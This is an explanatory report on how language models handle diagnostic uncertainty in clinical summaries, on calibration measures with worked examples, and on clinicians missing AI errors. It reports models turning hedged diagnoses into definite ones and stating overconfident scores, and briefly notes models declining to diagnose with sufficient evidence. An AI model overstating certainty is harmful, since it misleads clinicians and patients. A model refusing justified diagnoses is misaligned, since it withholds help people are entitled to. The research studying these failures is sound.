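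Three models released in 2025 (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each wrote a short handoff summary of every document for the next clinician and revised the text into plain language for a patient. Each model did both tasks twice, first with basic instructions and then with instructions to preserve doubt. The table shows the range across the three models. The percentages in the last two columns are out of only those statements whose condition the model still mentioned.

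| Task and instructions | Condition still mentioned | Original level kept | Made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, basic | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, preserve doubt | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, basic | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, preserve doubt | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

For every 100 statements about a condition in the source, Gemini's basic summaries mentioned 50 of the conditions. They kept the original level of certainty for about 23 and turned about 19 into definite statements. Leaving out the other 50 was not necessarily a fault, but the 19 made definite are more worrying because a reader has no reason to question them.

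The errors mostly made statements sound more certain. With basic instructions, the models added doubt to no more than about 2% of the retained statements, and shifted 4% to 6% part of the way towards certainty. All the outputs had similar scores, between 82% and 86%, on a common automatic measure of how closely two texts match in meaning, so a developer who relied on that measure would not have discovered the problem.

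The patient versions were worse than the summaries at preserving the doctor's doubts. If Mrs Doyle's daughter reads that her mother had a clot in her lung, she is unlikely to ask whether a scan confirmed it.

### Asking the models to preserve doubt

The longer instructions told the models not to turn uncertain or hedged statements into definite ones. They also told the models to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and stay close to the original meaning and level of detail. With these instructions, the share of statements that kept their level of certainty rose by 12 to 19 percentage points in the summaries but only 7 to 10 points in the patient versions. Because the instructions changed several things at once, the test cannot show how much of the gain came from the request to preserve doubt.

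Even in the best case, the model changed or lost the level of certainty in more than a third of the statements it kept. The gain may also have made the summaries less concise, since all three models mentioned more of the source's conditions when given the longer instructions.

Du and colleagues then tested whether a model could recognise doubt when asked to. They gave Gemini 500 short extracts, 100 from each level, along with definitions of the levels. It chose the right level for 78.4% of them. It was best at recognising that a condition was absent and worst at recognising "possible", which it had to distinguish from "probable" on one side and "indeterminate" on the other.

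The researchers also asked Gemini to rank several statements from most to least certain. It ordered 86% of pairs correctly and 48% of groups of five, which random guessing would get right only once in 120 tries. Gemini therefore recognised doubt much more reliably than it preserved it. The researchers suggest that the models prioritised brevity and fluency over doubt while writing. If so, separately checking each diagnosis in the draft against its source might catch many of the errors, though they did not test this.

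### Deployed products and human summarisers

The benchmark rates may differ from those for the summaries hospitals use. A commercial product may have a newer model, more detailed instructions or an automatic check against the source, and a clinician may correct the draft. The researchers also favoured documents with many levels of certainty, so their sample varied more in this respect than ordinary notes do. Still, the problem also occurs in practice. Doctors in the Stanford pilot noticed that some drafts had left out their doubts about the diagnosis.

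The benchmark could make the models look worse than they are. For example, an account of a hospital stay may describe pneumonia as "possible" on the first day and confirm it on the third. A good summary would then state that the patient had pneumonia. But the benchmark has no level for conditions that are definitely present, and it records each condition only once per document, so it could count that correct summary as an error. Du and colleagues also do not explain how they identified the level of certainty in the models' text, so they may have counted some faithful rewordings as lost doubt.

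The results may also understate the problem, because about a third of the 9,184 statements are plain negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and the researchers do not report results for each level separately. If the models usually kept the "no", they must have turned more than two in five of the doubtful statements into definite ones.

The labels are imperfect. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the extracted statements and judged 82% correct. The paper also lists "suspicious for" as an example of "probable" in one place but under "possible" in its full word list.

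Doctors might also leave out doubts when they summarise. Du and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned the habit from training text that often dropped hedges for simplicity. Rabaey and colleagues point out that radiologists leave parts of their reasoning out of reports to keep them short. In a fair comparison, doctors and models would summarise the same notes, and raters who did not know which summaries came from doctors would check every uncertain statement. Researchers would also need to test whether the changed wording leads to different treatment, which Du and colleagues plan to study.

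### Doctors read the same words differently

Even a summary that copies "possible" exactly may not convey what the doctor meant. *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019) describes a survey of radiologists at an academic hospital about 16 common phrases. About half preferred "may represent" for an intermediate likelihood. A reader who does not know the radiologist cannot tell whether an unusual phrase reflects an unusual degree of doubt or just a personal habit.

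Surveys comparing radiologists with the doctors who read their reports have produced more mixed results. In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, both groups took "cannot exclude" to mean the lowest likelihood of cancer spread, but radiologists took "consistent with" and "suspicious for" to mean a higher likelihood than primary care doctors did. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, found much closer agreement between 32 radiologists and 42 emergency doctors at one institution. The groups differed significantly on only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with", which radiologists again read as stronger. However, a survey of this size could easily miss smaller differences.

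Part of the conflict comes from comparing averages. In *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, individual doctors varied widely in how they rated the phrases, yet radiologists and referring doctors gave "suggestive of" almost the same average score. Mrs Doyle's care depends on one author and one reader, so agreement between group averages does little to protect her.

Doctors seem to agree more on how phrases rank by certainty than on exactly how much certainty each one conveys. Rabaey and colleagues had language models rank 42 phrases by certainty, then asked six doctors to compare 50 pairs. Individual doctors agreed with the ranking on 66% to 86% of the pairs, with an average of 78%. Context also matters, since "probably pneumonia given patient history" means something different from "probably pneumonia". A summary is therefore safer if it copies the doctor's phrase and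 the reason for the doubt than if it substitutes a supposed synonym.

Patients' interpretations of probability words vary even more. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies and found that the average meaning of "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. In 10 of 12 samples, most participants preferred numbers, alone or with words. Another option is to use fewer terms. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) identified five that both lay people and health professionals interpreted reliably.

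### Turning probabilities into words

A language model may also have to put another program's prediction into words, with no doctor's phrase to copy. It then needs to convey both the likelihood and the uncertainty. If software estimates Mrs Doyle's risk of returning to hospital at 35%, the likelihood is 35% and the uncertainty is how far the true risk might be from that figure.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this task with simulated predictions. For each prediction, a model received 100 estimates scattered around a central value. It had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Two of the six scenarios were medical: a cancer diagnosis and a severe allergic reaction to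 a drug.

The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger phrases for higher values, and took off points if it did not use all the phrases. GPT-5.4, the most advanced model in the test, scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty. The other eight scored from 0.18 to 0.78 for likelihood, and none scored above 0.33 for uncertainty. GPT-5.4 also gave the same answer every time it received the same input, so a doctor who repeated the question to check the answer would be falsely reassured about the uncertainty.

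Giving the models the central value and a measure of certainty directly did not improve their scores. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble choosing the words, not working out the statistics.

The low uncertainty scores are partly due to the design of the test. For a central value of 35%, estimates mostly fell between 23% and 49% in the least certain predictions, and between 32% and 38% in the most certain. Even the least certain predictions were not "completely uncertain", so a model could reasonably avoid that phrase, but lost points for doing so. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the models on how widely the estimates varied, GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

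## Does an AI system's stated confidence match how often it is right?

A language model's stated confidence is usually higher than its accuracy justifies. The two nearly match for the better recent models on medical exam questions, but even these models can give wrong answers with high stated confidence. Researchers have mostly tested confidence on short answers, so their results are a poor guide to the long summaries that hospitals use.

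A percentage avoids the ambiguity of words such as "possible". But a doctor who sees "90%" beside a diagnosis of pneumonia needs to know how the software produced that number and whether anyone has compared such numbers with how often the diagnoses were correct.

### How software obtains a confidence value

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had each model answer a medical question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. This method works with any chatbot, and the result is easy to read. It assumes that the model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong and express that on a scale, even though the score is itself generated text. Some models use very little of the scale. *Zero-shot multimodal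 large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images in a test on children's wrist X-rays.

A model may also abandon a confident answer without new evidence. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested how models responded when simulated patients questioned the models' diagnoses. Of the diagnoses to which it had given the top confidence rating, Qwen3.5-27B abandoned 3.5% after neutral follow-up questions and 38.7% when the patient simply disagreed.

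Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, software can take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 100%. For a longer answer, it can average the probabilities of all the tokens. This method needs only one run of the model, but it assumes that likely wording indicates a correct answer, which is not always true.

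Suppliers do not always release token probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not obtain them for GPT-5. In one of their tests, the small open model Mistral-7B stated an average confidence of 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 65.7%.

Software can also put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree. To do this well, it has to recognise when different words mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, usually by putting two answers together if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then:

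Semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy is zero if all the answers fall into one group, and rises as they spread over more groups. Suppose a model interprets Mrs Doyle's chest X-ray ten times and answers "pneumonia" four times, "lung infection" three times and "heart failure" three times. If the software treats these as three different answers, the entropy is 1.09. If it groups the first two together, seven answers point to an infection and three to heart failure, and the entropy falls to 0.61. This lower figure reflects only the uncertainty that matters for her treatment, which is whether she has an infection or heart failure.

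This method requires ten runs instead of one. It also assumes that a model will vary its answers when it does not know the right one, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small open model answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions in a standard set, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

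The researchers then searched for documents that supported other answers and asked the model to reconsider. It abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. The challenge therefore helped somewhat to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. For Mrs Doyle, the set might be "pneumonia or heart failure". The developers choose a coverage rate, such as 90%, and run the model on cases with known answers to find a cut-off at which the sets include the right answer that often. They then apply the same cut-off to new patients.

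The coverage rate holds only if the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. A cut-off based on emergency patients may fail on a rehabilitation ward. The rate is also an average, so coverage can be lower for patients with a particular disease. A system can also reach almost any coverage target by making its sets larger, but a list of eight possible diagnoses would not help Mrs Doyle's doctor much.

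Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers to each question, on three large open models. The sets were meant to include the right answer for 90% of the questions, and they did so for 85.5%, 90.1% and 93.8%. The model that missed the target had the smallest sets, which averaged 1.08 answers and so nearly always contained only one.

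### Measuring calibration

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

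Suppose that decision-support software makes 200 diagnoses, 120 of them with 95% confidence and 80 with 60% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 80 | 44 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.4 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 means that the software's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The ECE does not show whether the software is overconfident or underconfident. If 52 of the 80 less confident answers had been right, the software would have been underconfident by 5 points in that group, but the ECE would still be 0.11.

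The result also depends on how the researchers group the answers. In this altered example, putting all 200 answers into one group would reduce the ECE to 0.07, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would partly cancel out.

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) is not its rate of dangerous mistakes. A model that is always 80% confident and right 90% of the time is underconfident, yet it has an ECE of 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore does not mean that at least one in ten decisions is "confidently wrong", contrary to what Boie and colleagues write.

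The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, but a low score can reflect good accuracy as well as good calibration.

The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) can rank models differently, so a supplier could choose whichever measure suited its product. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared a Claude model and a Gemini model on autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), but Gemini had a much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251).

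### Why a calibrated system can miss its errors

A doctor with limited time needs to know which outputs to check. The system's confidence helps with this only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and it is separate from calibration.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random ranking.

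In the example above, the software gave 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,456 pairs, and the two are tied in 3,888:

AUROC = (3,456 + 3,888 ÷ 2) ÷ 8,400 ≈ 0.64

Now suppose the hospital corrects the overconfidence by having the software display 80% instead of 95%, and 55% instead of 60%. The ECE falls to zero for these 200 answers, but their order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.64. If the hospital asks a specialist to review only the answers marked 55%, she will see 36 of the 60 errors. The other 24, marked 80%, will go unreviewed.

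Software that gave every diagnosis a confidence of 70% and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a doctor decide which diagnoses to check. Scores can also rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If software gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, a doctor who took the 98% at face value would trust a wrong answer.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto found that the smallest of their ten open models, Llama-3.2-3B, was the best at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. But it was among the worst calibrated, and it answered only about half of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller models were accurate and well calibrated but poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones by confidence.

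### Results on medical exam questions

Testoni and Calixto tested models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. Semantic entropy was a better measure of confidence overall than token probabilities, but no model was best calibrated in every specialty. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated. A hospital that chose a model by its average score across specialties could therefore get one that is poorly calibrated for its own patients.

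The researchers also tried a method that takes less computation on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning, the questions, and the uses of "Wait". A simple formula based on these counts performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed only one run of the model. The researchers had to fit the formula to answers already marked right or wrong, and they have not yet validated it with clinicians.

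Boie and colleagues tested newer models and looked only at their stated confidence. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in a collection of Indian medical exam questions.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

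Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but clearly more overconfident. The average expected calibration error (ECE) across the models ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance probably explains part of that range. The researchers also did not control for question difficulty.

GPT-5's low ECE does not show that its stated confidence can help people find its errors. A model that is right 91% of the time could achieve an ECE close to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 91. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, GPT-5's stated confidence had no significant correlation with whether its answers were right (−0.09). The same was true of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5.

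### Doubt cues and missing answers

Exam questions normally contain enough information to answer them, but a doctor may have to act before test results arrive. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to imitate this situation with 500 questions from the same Indian collection. They added warnings of increasing strength. In the strongest, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain.

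GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its average confidence at about 80%. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time, with a confidence of about 90%. Mistral-7B got only half the questions right, but its average confidence was at least 97% under every warning. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but its results table shows no consistent fall.

The researchers treat the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but the warnings did not remove any facts from the questions, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. The warnings also reduced the share of GPT-4o's answers that were both wrong and highly confident, from 18.0% without a warning to 13.0% with the strongest one.

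In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38.2% of the questions and GPT-5 for 19.2%, so GPT-5 was wrong more often. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence in 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

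This experiment also left the clinical facts in place. If a question describes a clear case of pneumonia, deleting "pneumonia" from the options does not make the information insufficient, and "none of these" would have been a fairer option. Some of the figures for another model, LLaMA-3, are impossible. The paper reports that 82.8% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident, but that only 79.8% were wrong at all.

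*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tests whether models recognise when the evidence in a psychiatric case is incomplete. Even the most accurate models made many diagnoses when the evidence was insufficient. When prompted differently, they made the opposite error and declined to diagnose patients when the evidence was sufficient.

### Keeping other diagnoses open

Doctors often handle uncertainty by making a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the same. They questioned 21 models about 29 written cases from a medical manual, in stages from the differential diagnosis through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment.

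The models that Rao and colleagues tested often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. But every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work. The researchers conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early.

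The scoring may exaggerate the problem. A model failed a question unless it named every correct condition and no incorrect ones, so a list with five of the six correct conditions counted as a failure. In a separate analysis in the paper, accuracy on differential diagnosis was only about 8 percentage points lower than accuracy on choosing tests, which suggests that many of the failed lists were partly right.

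The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off and did not compare the models with doctors. They did not ask the models to state their confidence, so the study provides no evidence on calibration. A model could give an incomplete list and still correctly report low confidence in it.

epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. According to the summary, such models may be especially useful for second opinions early in care, when information is limited, but they still need testing in practice.

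Developers can also get a model to ask for missing information. Maximin Lange of King's College London and his colleagues noticed that models gave the same confidence score to unfamiliar cases as to textbook ones. They designed a framework called BODHI to make models hedge and seek context more often. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that BODHI raised the share of cases in which a model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97% for one model and from zero to about 74% for another. Lange's team has tested BODHI only on written cases. More questions could lead to better diagnoses, but they do not make a model's confidence scores more accurate.

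### Tests of newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 general questions that they kept private, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. Some required careful arithmetic, while others were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a street corner in Madrid on a particular day.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores among the models, both 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the average score for someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models, with 0.367. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model is well calibrated because it is newer or because a larger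 model in the same family is.

Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident, which is usually safer than being overconfident. However, none of the questions were about patients, and developers have since released newer models.

Models from the same period were still overconfident about medical images. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a 5, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition in 67% of cases, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Agreement was higher for diagnoses with higher ratings, so the ratings could help rank them. Dermatologists working from a patient's photographs can also be wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

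Asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how consistent its answers are may give a better estimate of confidence than asking the model to state it. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared the two methods, using 20 answers per case. For Gemini 3 Pro, the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, was 0.216 with stated confidence and 0.119 with consistency. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it fell only from 0.284 to 0.266. The two methods' margins of error overlapped for both models, so either difference could be due to chance.

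### Confidence in a long summary

A model answering an exam question chooses between four options, but the number of discharge summaries it could write for Mrs Doyle is practically unlimited. If the software displays "97% confident" above her 40-sentence summary, it is not clear what should be true 97% of the time. The figure might mean that each sentence has a 97% chance of being right. In that case, if errors are independent, the whole summary has only about a 30% chance of being free of them. A hurried reader would probably take the 97% to apply to the whole summary.

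One remedy is to divide the summary into separate claims and give each its own confidence score. Some evidence suggests that models can be well calibrated on single facts from a patient's record. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about records. Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% of them correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.039. An earlier version, Llama-3.1-70B, was slightly more accurate, at 95.7%, but its ECE was about three times as high, at 0.123.

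Scoring every claim in a longer text is harder. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to do it. On a set of trivia questions, the method gave Llama-3.1-8B an ECE of 0.200, compared with 0.046 for an ordinary prompt that included a few examples. The paper identifies claims that depend on one another as an open problem, and clinical summaries contain many of them. If the model is wrong that Mrs Doyle had a clot in her lung, it is probably also wrong about why her doctor changed the dose of her anticoagulant, and separate scores for the two sentences would not show that connection.

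Exams test whether an answer is medically correct, but a summary should report what the notes contain. A useful confidence score for a summary would therefore have to measure how likely each sentence is to match the notes.

None of these scores covers omissions, because a score can only be attached to a sentence that was written. Even short free-text answers can leave out a great deal. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested answers to questions about radiology reports, GPT-4o mini omitted information in 30.2% of its answers about how certain a diagnosis was.

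Sampling would not solve this problem. If the software never passes the negative scan report to the model, ten summaries of Mrs Doyle's stay could all mention a clot and leave out the scan, and their agreement would look like a reason for confidence.

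## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often miss errors in AI output. In one simulation, primary care physicians missed about two thirds of the errors researchers had planted in drafted messages. In another experiment, doctors given partly faulty advice diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors given sound advice. Doctors can still do better with AI than without it if its advice is right often enough, though some ignore advice that would have helped them. The experiments mostly used invented patients or stored scans. They tested doctors, so the results may not hold for nurses or claims staff.

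### Wrong statements and missing ones

Van Zyl's (2026) commentary *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the software did not flag).

If the doctor at the rehabilitation facility believes the false diagnosis of pulmonary embolism in Mrs Doyle's discharge summary and raises her anticoagulant dose, although her breathing and oxygen level are normal, that is a commission error. If the summary also leaves out an abnormal kidney test and nobody at the facility repeats it, that is an omission error, which is harder to prevent because nothing prompts the doctor to look for the test.

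*MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating an AI system's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. Karraz and Shahin expect the habit to grow as clinicians come to trust a system. They also expect it to go unrecognized in incident reports, because the record will show that a clinician overlooked something but will contain no misleading AI advice. They have not tested either prediction.

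Their example is software that finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If 2 in 100 patients have a nodule, the software will miss a nodule in about 1 of every 1,000 patients. A radiologist who relaxes when the software finds nothing will therefore nearly always be right, so she will seldom learn from experience to look harder.

### Experiments with medical images

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system (not a language model). For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

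*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and for only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures show how strongly the suggestions influenced the radiologists, but they don't measure how much harm the wrong ones did. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same images without one. The gap between the figures may come partly from correct suggestions improving the ratings, as well as from wrong ones making them worse.

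The system was also simulated. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and real software may make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot. The simulated system was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, which gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious. They might follow a rare error from a reliable product more readily, although such a product would mislead them less often.

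*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* offers a better comparison because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless anatomy as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that AI errors don't influence experts, and the mammography experiment found that they do.

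AI can also make radiologists less likely to find disease. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a 2024 study, radiologists averaged 13 seconds per mammography exam with AI support and 21 without it. With AI, they raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell by 7%. This is consistent with radiologists relaxing when the AI flagged nothing. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the balance between missed cancers and false alarms could differ in practice.

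Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays despite such a warning.

### Faulty diagnostic advice from a language model

A language model gives advice in sentences, often with reasons, so a doctor has more to check than with a single rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

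Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

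Physicians given partly faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given faulty advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

The 14-point gap is an average over all six patients, but the researchers altered the advice for only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect of reading faulty advice was probably larger still.

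The course had taught the physicians to be critical of AI output, but they apparently did not know which recommendations were faulty. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to spot, and put the cases in random order so that nobody would detect a pattern. Doctors in ordinary practice are in much the same position, since they know that AI makes mistakes but not when.

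The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether partly faulty advice is worse than none. Suppose that correct advice adds 10 points to the score an unaided doctor would get. Given a 28-point gap between correct and faulty advice, faulty advice then takes away 18. If a share p of the advice is faulty, the average change is:

10 × (1 − p) − 18 × p = 10 − 28p

On these assumptions, doctors benefit from the advice on average as long as less than about 36% of it is faulty. But the advice helps some patients and leaves others worse off, and an average score does not show how badly any of them might be harmed.

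A newer experiment did include unaided doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to each consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them only in a randomly selected group of consultations, where they appeared as the doctor and patient talked.

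The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. Their list included the right one in 62.3% of consultations when they could not see the AI's suggestions and 74.6% when they could. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if the doctor could not.

The 38.8% matters because doctors and software can make the same mistake independently, especially in a hard case. Without testing doctors who could not see the suggestions, the researchers might have attributed all of the 55.8% to automation bias. Their best estimate of the AI's influence is the difference of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

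The gain in accuracy may also be smaller in practice, because the doctors could not use any other diagnostic aids, so the experiment compared AI with no help at all. Consultations took 10.7% longer with AI. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations, although the researchers published their data and analysis code.

### Errors in drafted messages

When a doctor reviews an AI draft, she may approve it without first forming an opinion of her own. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied this task with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the errors were:

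- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Two of the errors, a misspelt name and outdated advice, were visible in the drafts. To catch the other two, physicians had to notice what a draft had failed to recognise. Most physicians missed errors of both types, so the experiment does not suggest that an error is easy to catch just because it is visible in the text.

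Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting it. Editing therefore does not prove that a doctor checked the content, just as the lighter editing of AI drafts at NYU Langone did not prove that those drafts were better.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. They knew that AI had written the drafts and that their task was to review them. Neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions a warning that some drafts contained planted errors.

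The experiment had only 20 participants and four errors, and the physicians were replying to fictitious patients. A doctor might read more carefully when a real child is ill or recognise a problem because she knows the family, but she would also have other work waiting.

### Why doctors miss errors

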